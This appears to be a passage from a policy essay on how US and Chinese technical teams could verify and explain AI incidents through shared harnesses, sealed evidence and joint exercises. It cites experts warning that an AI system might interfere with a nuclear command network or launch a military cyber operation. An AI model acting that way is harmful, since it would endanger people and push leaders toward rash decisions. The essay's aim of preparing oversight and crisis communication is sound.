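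The testers need an agreed harness, the tools for fingerprinting and sealing, and a contract with the host. Both governments should clear a short list of evidence for release in advance. Brookings recommends frequent contact between government technical experts, with no concessions in exchange. The experts could work on these tasks at their meetings.

Some crises would move too fast for the arrangement above, which takes about three days at best. In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network or launching a military cyber operation. They warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Leaders could then rely only on what officials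 had already learned, including whether the other side usually answers and whether its earlier messages turned out to be true.

Joint exercises are the best way to learn this, but the best-documented ones each cover only part of what is needed. The crisis games in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had mixed teams but, as described, no logs. The network's joint tests kept logs but included no Chinese testers. APCERT's yearly drill includes CNCERT, but its teams practise reporting an attack rather than explaining a model's behaviour.

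A first US-Chinese exercise could use a published model and an invented log. One team would send the other an alert at an unexpected hour, and both would work through all seven steps. The organisers should measure how long the reply took, whether the fingerprints matched, and how many differences the teams could explain within a day. They should also plant an error in one team's harness without telling either team. If the teams found it from each other's logs, as the Singaporean and American testers did in 2024, they would have practised the skill they would need most in a real incident.
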